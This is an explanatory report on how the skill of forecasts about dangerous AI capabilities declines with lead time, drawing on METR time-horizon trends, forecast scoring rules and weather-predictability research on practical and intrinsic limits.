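# How forecast skill for dangerous AI capabilities decays with lead time

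## Lead time, forecast skill and the skill horizon

A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to do something that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks, helping to develop biological weapons or automating AI research. Forecasters try to estimate when an AI system will first have such a capability, or how likely one is to have it by a given date. They work mostly for governments and the developers of advanced AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that many leading developers have committed to measuring specific capabilities and choosing their safeguards based on the results.

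Capability evaluations measure what an existing AI system can do under stated conditions. Safeguards take time to build, and a developer that starts on them only after a positive result already has the dangerous system. A warning is therefore useful only to the extent that it leaves time to prepare. If a safeguard takes six months to put in place, a correct warning eight months ahead leaves enough time, but with an equally correct warning three months ahead, the capability will exist for three months before the safeguard is ready.

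A forecast's lead time is the time between issuing it and the event or measurement it concerns. Users want long lead times, but forecasts get worse as lead time grows. Meteorologists have studied this tension since the 1960s. They distinguish the practical limit of forecasting, which is how far ahead today's measurements and models allow a useful forecast, from the intrinsic limit, which would remain even with nearly perfect measurements and models. The distinction matters to anyone paying for better warnings, because better tests can extend only the practical limit.

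### Scaling laws and the METR time horizon

Most quantitative forecasts of AI extend either a scaling law or a trend over calendar time. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's error or score to its size, its data or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it. A common form is

error = E + A × C^(−a)

where C is training compute and researchers estimate the constants E, A and a from models they have already trained. Each doubling of C multiplies the second term by the same factor, 2^(−a). With a = 0.05, for instance, that term shrinks by about 3 percent per doubling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls the consistency of such laws over several orders of magnitude of compute surprising. It also points out that the link between this error and the abilities people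 care about is unclear. For a language model the error is usually the error in predicting the next word of a text, and a low error there does not directly reveal whether the model can break into a computer network.

The best-known trend over calendar time comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems for risky abilities. The METR time horizon of a model is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR's researchers assemble tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds (picking out the script from four file names) and others take eight hours or more (rewriting a financial testing tool so that it runs thirty times faster). Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and for the remainder METR relies on estimates.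 The AI system then attempts each task several times, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the logistic function gives a probability of one half, so h is the METR time horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, a rise of nearly twelve doublings.

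People often misread the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is not how long an AI system can work unattended, and that a two-hour horizon does not mean the system can do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, which is untrue of most work. METR warned on the same page in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the 228 tasks then in use. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

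Doublings are a convenient unit for progress and forecast errors because METR time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but an error of one doubling is more serious in some parts of the scale than in others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and modelled a task's difficulty for AI as a flexible function of how long the task takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. A model whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

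### Three measures of lead time

Calendar months are the measure that matters for preparation. Laws, safeguards and security teams all take months, whatever the technology does meanwhile.

Researchers who work with scaling laws usually measure lead time in training compute instead. They train a series of small models and predict the score of a model that will use, say, ten times as much compute. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the most advanced models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, so at that pace a tenfold lead corresponds to about 18 months. But that pace describes the industry's largest models over many years. A single developer that already owns the machines can train its small models in one month and begin the large one in the next, in which case the tenfold lead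 lasts only as long as the large training run. Converting calendar time into compute is also unreliable, because a capability can arrive through better algorithms or better elicitation (the effort to get a model's best performance in a test) with no growth in training compute.

The third measure is the number of training steps, the successive small adjustments by which a single model learns. A developer can test a model partway through training and predict what the finished model will do. If a 100-day run proceeds at a steady rate and the developer tests the model after 60 percent of the steps, the lead time is 40 days minus the testing time. METR estimates that one of its own evaluations takes at least one to two weeks.

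A claim that a method "predicts capabilities well in advance" is incomplete without the unit of lead time, such as compute or calendar time, because a forecast over a hundredfold range of compute may give three years of warning or a few weeks.

### Scoring a forecast

An error has no meaning until there is something to compare it with. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature that misses by two degrees is poor in a place where the temperature never varies and good where it swings by twenty. Forecasters therefore measure skill, the improvement over a simple reference forecast that takes no expertise to make:

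skill score = 1 − (forecast error ÷ reference error)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast as accurate as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Forecasters measure the "error" in this formula with a scoring rule, which they choose based on the kind of question.

Where the answer is yes or no, such as whether a model will pass a given test of cyberattack by December, the usual rule is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. The rule leaves forecasters no reason to shade their opinions. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

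p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and the first term on the right vanishes only when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The second term stays even for a forecaster who knows the true chance exactly.

In a small example, developers release 20 models, and two turn out to cross a danger threshold. The reference forecaster knows only this base rate and gives every model a 10 percent chance, for an average Brier score of 0.09. A second forecaster gives 60 percent to the two that cross and 10 percent to the others, for a score of 0.025 and a skill of 0.72. A third does the same but also gives 60 percent to four harmless models. These four false alarms raise the score to 0.095 and lower the skill to just below zero, even though the third forecaster caught both dangerous models. A government that minds a missed danger far more than a false alarm might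 still prefer the third forecaster to the base rate, because the Brier score doesn't weight mistakes by the harm they do.

For a quantity, such as the METR time horizon of the best model a year from now, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The forecaster gives a whole probability distribution. From it one can draw the cumulative curve F(x), the forecast probability that the quantity will turn out no greater than x. The outcome has a cumulative curve of its own, a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value. The CRPS is the area under the squared gap between the two curves:

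CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − F_obs(x))² dx

The CRPS is zero for a forecast that puts all its probability on the right value, and it is larger if the distribution is in the wrong place or too wide. If the forecaster names a single value with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the outcome. *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, by Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, illustrates the score with a measure of air pressure whose observed value is near 560. The reference distribution is centred on 550 and has a CRPS of 7.4. Forecasts centred on 555, 558 and 561, issued at progressively shorter lead times, score 3.8, 1.9 and 0.3. Their skill scores are 0.49, 0.74 and 0.96.

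### The skill horizon

In that example, skill falls as lead time grows. The skill horizon is the lead time at which a forecast stops beating its reference forecast. Buizza and Leutbecher measured it for weather forecasts. Their forecast was an ensemble of 51 runs of a weather model from slightly different starting conditions, treated as a probability distribution and corrected for the model's average bias. Their reference was 100 stretches of real weather from the same season in the previous 20 years. They compared the average CRPS of the two sets at each lead time out to 32 days, for 107 starting dates between July 2012 and July 2013. The skill horizon was the lead time at which the forecast's score stopped being significantly lower than the reference's, at the 99 percent level. For the weather at one place and moment, it was between 16 and 23 days.

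The reason for scoring whole distributions applies well outside meteorology. When the lead time is so long that a single forecast bears no relation to what happens, forecast and outcome are like two independent draws from the same long-run distribution. If that distribution has variance V, the average squared difference between the draws is 2V, while a person who always names the long-run average has an average squared error of only V. At somewhat shorter lead times, the single forecast still contains some information but already has a larger average squared error than the long-run average, because the forecaster has committed to one value. A forecaster who names a single year for the arrival of a dangerous capability loses that information, but one who gives a distribution can keep it by widening the distribution as the lead time grows.

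The statistical test also makes the skill horizon depend on the number of cases. With fewer cases, the average scores are more uncertain, so the difference stops being statistically significant at a shorter lead time, even if the forecasts are just as good. Weather centres can check new forecasts every day at thousands of points on the globe, but METR (2026) could re-estimate only 14 models when it revised its set of tasks in January 2026, and 11 of those were state of the art. A skill horizon computed from so few models will reflect the sample size as well as the quality of the forecasts.

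### The choice of reference forecast

In weather forecasting, the reference is easy to find. The distribution of January temperatures in a town changes little from one decade to the next, so the past distribution, called climatology, can serve as a forecast for any future January. Its average error is the same at every lead time. The average error of a real forecast grows with lead time, and the skill horizon is the lead time at which it reaches that of climatology. Warner (2010), in *Predictability*, also allows persistence, the assumption that present conditions will continue, as a reference.

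AI capability has no stable long-run average at which forecast error could level off. The average METR time horizon since 2019 does not match any system that anyone would use now, and next year it will be even further from the frontier. Three baselines could be used instead, and they give different results.

A forecast of "no change" is the counterpart of the persistence baseline in weather forecasting. It is a fair baseline over a few weeks, when there may be no new model, but over two years it is so weak that nearly any forecast of growth beats it.

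The existing trend is a harder reference to beat. A forecaster who beats it has predicted a change of pace, which is what a government would most like to know about. But the forecaster must first choose which period to estimate the trend from. METR estimated a doubling time of about 196 days using all models since 2019, 131 days using those since 2023 and 89 days using those since 2024. Over 24 months, these rates would produce 3.7, 5.6 and 8.2 doublings.

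For yes/no questions, the natural reference is a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The first occurrence of a dangerous capability has no precedent, so the forecaster must use related cases, perhaps by counting how often new models have crossed earlier thresholds within a year of coming close. Two people can in good faith choose different cases and get different base rates, which gives the same forecast two different skill scores.

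### A seven-month forecast of a four-month world

A worked example shows how much this choice matters. A forecaster assumes that the METR time horizon of the best model doubles every 7 months, when it actually doubles every 4. The forecaster knows the starting point exactly, and growth is perfectly smooth. Both doubling times are realistic. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, cites their evidence of a possible change from seven months to four in 2024. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update.

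After L months, the true value has doubled L/4 times and the forecast value L/7 times. The forecast is therefore too low by 3L/28 doublings, or about 0.107 doublings per month of lead time. The error is 0.64 doublings at 6 months (a factor of 1.6), 1.29 at 12 months (a factor of 2.4) and 2.57 at 24 months (a factor of 5.9).

The "no change" forecast has an error equal to the total growth, L/4. The ratio of the forecast's error to this one is 3/7 at every lead time, because L cancels. The skill score, computed from squared errors, is therefore always 1 − (3/7)², or about 0.82. Measured against this reference, the forecast never reaches its skill horizon, even though its error grows without limit.

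The same forecast scores very differently against other references. If the reference is the seven-month trend, it is identical to the forecast, and skill is zero at every lead time. If the reference is a trend with a five-month doubling time, it misses by only L/20, and the skill score is −3.6. The score of 0.82 therefore reflects the weakness of the "no change" reference far more than the forecaster's skill.

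Users of a warning care mainly about the date. If a capability measure doubles every 4 months but the forecaster expects it to double every 7, a threshold two doublings away arrives in month 8 instead of month 14, six months earlier than forecast. A threshold four doublings away arrives in month 16 instead of month 28, twelve months earlier than forecast. If a safeguard takes ten months to build and the developer starts ten months before the forecast date, work on the safeguard for the four-doubling threshold begins in month 18, two months after the capability has arrived.

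A forecaster can revise the forecast as new data arrive. According to Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the research group could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months in simulations with artificial data. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four is a speed-up of only 1.75, so three months is an optimistic estimate for detecting it. If the forecaster corrects the growth rate in month 3, a threshold that was four doublings away is still 13 months off, which leaves enough time for the ten-month safeguard. A threshold that was two doublings away is only 5 months off, which is too soon for the safeguard to be ready.

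Ajeya Cotra, an analyst of AI progress who now works at METR, published predictions in January 2026, when the longest measured METR time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had become faster (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within two months, METR's estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. However, the 95 percent interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than three and a half doublings, so the estimate alone cannot distinguish a faster trend from a fluke.

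### An error budget

Cotra's difficulty brings in a kind of error that the example left out. Forecasters may have the growth rate wrong, and they may also have the starting point wrong. And events may intervene that nobody could have foreseen. The following formula for the three together is an invention for illustration, and so are the numbers in it. It gives the variance of the forecast error, in squared doublings, at a lead time of L months:

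variance = s0² + sg²L² + sw²L

The starting error, s0, is the error in measuring what the best model can do now. Meteorologists call its counterpart initial-condition error. The starting error stays the same as lead time increases, so a forecaster who begins half a doubling too low remains half a doubling too low. The error in the growth rate, sg, adds the same amount to the forecast error every month, so its contribution to the variance rises with the square of the lead time, L. The last term represents shocks, which are small monthly surprises unrelated to one another. Some of them offset others, so their variance rises only in proportion to L. The formula treats the three errors as independent, so their variances add.

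The budget below uses s0 = 0.5 doublings, sg = 0.05 doublings per month and sw = 0.2 doublings per square root of a month.

| Lead time | Variance from starting error | Variance from growth rate | Variance from shocks | Standard error (doublings) | Standard error with s0 halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
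| 24 months | 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 1.63 | 1.57 |

At 6 months, the starting error is the largest source of error, and halving it cuts the standard error from 0.76 to 0.63. At 24 months, halving it cuts the standard error only from 1.63 to 1.57, while halving the growth-rate error would cut it to 1.25. On these numbers, better evaluations mainly improve forecasts at short lead times. This assumes that a starting error stays the same size. In the atmosphere small starting errors grow, so measuring the present accurately improves a weather forecast much more than it improves these forecasts.

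The invented value of s0 is about right for random error. In January 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, which implies a standard error of roughly half a doubling. Systematic error could be larger. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a consistent bias in the human timings, as large as the differences between individuals, would shift the estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of that analysis. Kwa and colleagues are likewise more confident in the slope of the trend than in the figure for any one model.

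A precise measurement of the past slope does not show that sg is small, because sg concerns the slope over the period to come. The gap between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time is 0.107 doublings per month, about twice the value in the table. When Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to tasks that take a person a month, they attributed most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to the difference between test tasks and real work, neither of which their error bars cover. Shocks are even harder to quantify, since, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes, a forecaster who extends a trend cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

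The budget also shows that "no change" is a poor reference. If growth rates centre on one doubling every four months, skill against "no change" is 0.80 at 6 months, 0.89 at 12 and 0.93 at 24. Skill rises even though the forecast's standard error more than doubles, because the error of "no change" grows faster.

A fixed tolerance is more useful for planning safeguards. Suppose a developer can accept a standard error of one doubling, which at this pace is about four months of uncertainty in the date. The forecast stays within that tolerance up to a lead time of 11 months. Halving the starting error extends the limit to 13 months, and halving the growth-rate error instead extends it to 15. If both errors vanished, leaving only the shocks, the limit would be 25 months. In this hypothetical example, the first three figures are practical limits, and 25 months is the intrinsic limit if no method,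 present or future, could foresee the shocks.

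## Intrinsic and practical limits in weather and climate forecasting

Meteorologists can estimate both limits by experiment, because they have equations for the atmosphere and can rerun one forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out much of the theory in papers between 1963 and 1996. Researchers usually cite his 1996 paper and a 2012 paper by Melhauser and Zhang for the distinction between the two limits. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, gives the definitions in current use, which also account for errors in boundary conditions, such as sea surface temperature.

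The practical limit changes over time. The model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gave useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns about 7 days ahead in the late 1980s and about 10 days ahead by 2018. By convention, a forecast is useful if its departures from the seasonal normal have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed departures.

### How a forecast error grows

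In 1963 Lorenz showed that a system of only three equations can be chaotic. Two runs that start from almost the same state drift apart exponentially until they have nothing in common. The exponential phase has to end, because two states of the atmosphere can differ only so much. Once a forecast is as far from the real weather as a randomly chosen day of the same season would be, its error has saturated. An equation from Lorenz's 1982 paper covers both phases:

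dε/dt = aε(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its saturated value, and a is a growth rate per day. While ε is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the error grows by the same factor every day. As ε approaches 1, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a stop.

In this equation, each halving of a small starting error extends the forecast by the same amount, one doubling time. Buizza and Leutbecher report that estimates of the doubling time fell from 5 days in 1966 to 3 days in 1969 and about 2 days in Lorenz's 1982 study of 100 days of ECMWF forecasts. The 1960s estimates, combined with the starting errors of the time, implied a practical limit of about two weeks, which better measurements would have extended. With a doubling time of two days, extending a forecast by a month takes 15 halvings, or a starting error about 33,000 times smaller, which would be difficult to achieve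 but is possible under the equation.

### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

Lorenz showed in 1969 that, under certain conditions, reducing the initial error cannot extend the range of a weather forecast indefinitely. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and errors grow faster in the small ones. An error confined to small eddies soon makes them unpredictable. They disturb eddies twice as large, which disturb still larger ones, until the error reaches the weather systems on a forecast map.

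Suppose that the last step, in which errors in motions of 2,500 km spoil motions of 5,000 km, takes five days. (The five days are invented for illustration.) Suppose also that each halving of size cuts the delay to 0.63 of the previous one. The next steps down then take 3.15 days, 1.98 days, 1.25 days and so on, and the total is

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The sum has infinitely many terms but is only about 2.7 times its largest term. An observing system that perfectly captured every motion larger than 5 km would halve the scale of the starting error ten times. The steps below that size add up to about three hours, so any further improvement in measurement could extend the forecast by at most that much.

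The factor of 0.63 depends on how the wind's energy is spread over motions of different sizes. Let k be the wavenumber, the number of waves per unit of distance, so a large k means small motions. Let the energy spectrum fall off as k^(−p). The typical wind speed at a given scale is proportional to the square root of (k × k^(−p)). An eddy's turnover time is its size divided by its speed, so it is proportional to k^(−(3−p)/2). If an error takes about one turnover time to reach the next scale, each halving of size multiplies the delay by 2^(−(3−p)/2).

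For p = 5/3, this factor is 0.63. For p = 3, it is exactly 1, so every step takes as long as the one before and the sum has no upper bound. A small enough starting error would then allow a forecast of any length. The limit is finite only if the spectrum is shallower than k^(−3).

According to Buizza and Leutbecher, the real atmosphere's spectrum is close to k^(−5/3) for motions of intermediate size and close to k^(−3) for weather systems and planetary waves. The k^(−5/3) range is enough to make the limit finite, but the factor of 0.63 does not hold at larger scales, so the series cannot give a reliable number of days. Lorenz's own calculation gave 16.8 days in one configuration, but it used equations for two-dimensional flow, which leave out the clouds and rain where the fastest errors arise.

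Meteorologists now call the effect Lorenz described in 1969 the butterfly effect, although his paper mentions a sea gull rather than a butterfly. Popular accounts use the name for the simpler sensitivity to initial conditions that he described in 1963, which sets no final limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach.

### Experiments with nearly perfect starting data

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument in ECMWF's full operational weather model, which has a grid spacing of 9 km. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set of runs, the ten starting states differed from each other by as much as present measurement uncertainty allows. In the other, the differences were a tenth as large. They measured how far the runs diverged from each other, so the test treats the model as perfect and the starting state as the only source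 of error.

The runs diverged completely after 10 to 12 days with realistic starting errors and after 14 to 15 days with errors a tenth as large. The smaller errors grew to the size of today's starting errors in only three or four days, and from then on the two sets of runs behaved alike. Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit for midlatitude weather at about 10 days and the intrinsic limit at about two weeks. They estimate that starting data ten times as accurate could extend forecasts by up to five days. Halving the starting error would extend them by about two days.

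One forecast for 8 January 2016 illustrates complete divergence. Northern Europe had a severe cold spell that day, and temperatures were near normal across most of the contiguous United States. The main 15-day forecast missed the European cold. After the researchers changed its starting state by a tenth of today's measurement error, the same model predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States.

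To describe these results, Zhang and colleagues used a version of Lorenz's equation with a second constant:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

The constant b stands for error that keeps arriving from small scales, chiefly from thunderstorms and other convection, however small ε is. Integrating the equation gives the time in which an error grows from ε0 to half its saturated value:

T = ln[(a + 2b)(1 − ε0) ÷ (aε0 + b)] ÷ (a + b)

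As ε0 shrinks, T grows without bound if b is zero but approaches a ceiling if b is positive. The table uses invented values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.005 per day. Since ε is a squared error, each row corresponds to measurements ten times as accurate as those in the row above.

| Starting error ε0 | Days to half saturation if b = 0 | Days to half saturation if b = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
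| 0.0001 | 18.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.000001 | 27.6 | 9.2 |

Even with b in place, the first tenfold improvement extends the forecast by more than a day, but the second adds almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their fitted curves, where reducing ε0 to one ten-billionth would extend the forecast by hours or perhaps minutes.

Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, reached a similar result with a different model and 12 weather situations. They reduced the starting errors in steps from 100 percent of today's level to 0.1 percent. Because their 40 km grid was too coarse for individual storms, they added a random element to the part of the model that represents convection. Perfecting the starting state gained 4 to 5 days of predictability, nearly all of it from the cut to 10 percent. Errors grow differently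 below about that level. Today's errors are mostly large-scale and amplify directly in the large-scale flow, whereas much smaller errors grow first through the heat released as water condenses in clouds.

The same group has also estimated how much of the remaining gap comes from the models. Craig and Selz's *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction* counts a forecast as lost when its error reaches half of saturation. The intrinsic limit is then 13 days, a perfect model with today's starting data would reach 8.5 days, and ECMWF's model reaches 7. Better starting data could therefore add 4 to 5 days, and a better model only 1 to 2. Those better data need not come from more instruments, since Craig and Selz attribute only about a quarter of the improvement in ECMWF's forecasts between 2002 and 2018 to the observing network.

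All these figures measure how runs of the same weather model diverge from each other, so they apply to the atmosphere only if errors grow at roughly the right rate in the models. As one check, Zhang and colleagues ran a pair of forecasts with an American model that has a 3 km grid and different physics, and errors grew at much the same rate. They expect finer models to add fast-growing small-scale errors, which would make the two-week limit slightly optimistic, but they do not rule out a longer limit.

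### Why some forecasts have skill after two weeks

Buizza and Leutbecher's skill horizon of 16 to 23 days for the weather at one place and moment exceeds the two-week limit partly because they use a less demanding test. Zhang and colleagues stop at 10 days, when the correlation drops below 0.6. The skill horizon only requires a forecast to beat climatology, which a forecast with a correlation of 0.2 can still do, although it is of little use to most people. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) acknowledges that skill close to the horizon is very small and that few users may be able to exploit it.

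Scoring an ensemble instead of a single forecast has a fairly small effect on the skill horizon. For the pressure pattern about 5 km up, a single forecast had a skill horizon of 17 days in the northern hemisphere and 21.5 in the southern when compared with a random stretch of past weather. The ensemble had a horizon of 22 days in the northern hemisphere and 19 in the southern when compared with the full range of past weather. Correcting for the model's average bias accounted for about three days of the skill horizon outside the tropics.

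The rest of the explanation is that oceans, sea ice and soil moisture change slowly, and errors in them grow slowly too. These slower parts of the system continue to shift the odds of warm, cold or wet weather after the atmosphere has lost all trace of its own starting state. ECMWF's model includes an ocean, so its ensemble can capture some of that shift. Lorenz's calculation had no ocean, and Zhang and colleagues designed their experiments to measure the divergence of the atmosphere.

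Slow influences are easiest to see in averages, because averaging removes the fast detail that nobody can predict. For temperature about 1.5 km above the northern hemisphere, the skill horizon was 23 days for a single moment, 25 days for a two-day average and more than 28 days for an eight-day average. The last figure is only a lower bound because the forecasts stopped at day 32. Across all the variables and regions, each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon.

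In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) apply this idea to forecasts two weeks to two months ahead. They argue that machine-learned weather models do badly at this range largely because their training rewards fine detail. Their model predicts only the slowly varying components. Its skill is comparable to that of ECMWF's ensemble, and better on several measures in weeks 5 and 6.

Smaller and more violent weather can't be forecast nearly as far ahead. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, points out that the familiar two-week limit comes from the large-scale pressure pattern alone, and gives a limit of 1 to 3 days for tropical cyclone intensity. The table compares the published figures.

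| What the forecast concerns | Lead time | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain from storms and storm clusters | 1–2 days | range of predictability | Kieu |
| Intensity of a tropical cyclone after its peak | 1–3 days | range of predictability | Kieu |
| Winds on scales under 200 km | under 3 days | intrinsic limit | Zhang and colleagues |
| Winds on scales under 1,000 km | under 10 days | intrinsic limit | Zhang and colleagues |
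| Midlatitude weather systems | about 10 days | useful skill with today's data | Zhang and colleagues |
| Midlatitude weather systems | about 2 weeks | intrinsic limit | Zhang and colleagues |
| Weather at one place and moment | 16–23 days | any detectable skill | Buizza and Leutbecher |
| Eight-day average temperature, northern hemisphere | over 28 days | any detectable skill | Buizza and Leutbecher |
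| Monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño | months | skilful forecasts | Buizza and colleagues |

The limit of weather forecasting depends on the quantity being forecast, how much detail the user wants and how little skill the user will accept.

### Predictability from the starting state and from outside forcing

A person in Paris in January can say with confidence that July will be warmer, without knowing anything about today's weather, because the sun will be higher. Lorenz distinguished two kinds of predictability. The first, which ordinary weather forecasts rely on, comes from knowing the starting state. The second, which the July forecast relies on, comes from knowing outside conditions, or forcing, and concerns the statistics of the weather rather than its day-to-day sequence.

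Climate projections rely on the second kind. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes their goal as estimating how the statistics of the Earth system change when greenhouse gases, aerosols or land use change. The butterfly effect makes the order of warm and cold days unpredictable, but a stronger greenhouse effect still makes warm days more common.

Forecasts of the second kind can have errors that more accurate measurements of today's weather would not correct. A projection for 2080 can fail because emissions differ from those assumed or because the model responds too strongly to them. Seasonal forecasts combine the two kinds. Forecasters start from the measured state of the Pacific, predict how its temperature will change, and treat that temperature as an outside influence on the atmosphere.

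Ecologists have borrowed this framework, including the skill horizon, which they call the forecast limit. *Predictability or pondering prediction* (Wesselkamp) describes a test with a neural network that forecasts soil temperature and moisture at a site in southern France. Soil temperature was hard to predict near the surface and easier at depth, where the weather has less effect. The main difficulty seemed to be uncertainty about the forcing, meaning the weather that drives soil conditions, whereas in weather forecasting the starting conditions often set the limit. A better weather forecast would therefore improve such a soil forecast more than better soil sensors would.

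### Machine-learned models and the two-week limit

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now beat the best physics-based models on many measures up to two weeks ahead. They have also reopened the question of the intrinsic limit, because the limit doesn't appear in them as expected.

In a physics-based model, a tiny error grows in three stages. It first disrupts the clouds in areas of heavy rain, within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflowing air then carry the disturbance away from the storms. Finally, it grows within the large-scale flow until, after about two weeks, even planetary-scale patterns are unpredictable. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested six machine-learned models for this sequence. Each model ran from five initial states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty, and a physics-based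 model with a grid as fine as 2.5 km provided the comparison.

None of the six machine-learned models reproduced the sequence of error-growth stages. Some showed no fast early growth and no sign of a final limit. In others, small errors grew fast, but only because of numerical noise, and for some models the result depended on the type of computer chip. This does little harm to current forecasts, because their starting errors are large enough to begin in the third stage. But a machine-learned model's apparent insensitivity to tiny errors is poor evidence about the atmosphere.

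Selz and Craig suspected that the missing butterfly effect came from the training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested this with a simplified atmosphere devised by Lorenz, which couples 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and varied only how much of the system the training data covered. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast well but had no butterfly effect. The network trained on the full data developed rapid error growth like that of the true system, and its forecasts were about seven times worse.

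Pangu-Weather, one of the models in Selz and Craig's test, shows the same trade-off. The version that advances the forecast 24 hours at a time is useful out to 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the 1-hour version. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse data let a network learn the average effect of small-scale motions without acquiring their rapid error growth.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to search in hindsight for better starting states. For each date in 2020, an algorithm repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The search succeeded for all 732 starting times and reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim extended the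 search to 32 days. The correlation between the forecasts and the real weather stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained detectable for 33.

Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors destroyed all skill within two weeks, the starting states they found, whose forecasts stay close to the real weather for a month, should not exist. They think small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. But they define the limit differently from Lorenz, as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. Lorenz's limit concerns how fast neighbouring states separate. It allows for such starting states, since a perfect model started from the exact truth would match the real weather indefinitely. It rules out finding them from measurements that contain any error, and Vonich and Hakim found theirs by using the weather that followed.

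*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers a reconciliation in which the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, while the search picks out slow, large-scale patterns that stay predictable for longer. The version of GraphCast in the experiment fits this explanation, because its grid is too coarse to represent anything as small as a storm.

A less favourable explanation is that the adjusted starting states partly cancel GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), they left the starting states alone and adjusted a small part of GraphCast for each date instead. This reduced the forecast error over ten days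 by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the starting states. The improvement alone therefore cannot show whether the starting states or the model was at fault.

They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. With this restriction, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 percent instead of 79, while the improvement in Pangu-Weather rose from 14 percent to 21. Much of the original improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim are now unsure whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer intrinsic limit, because they cannot separate real correction from overfitting. A forecast from a starting state chosen without knowledge of the outcome would be a stronger test, but they do not yet have a way to find such a state in real time.

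## Errors in measuring what AI can do now

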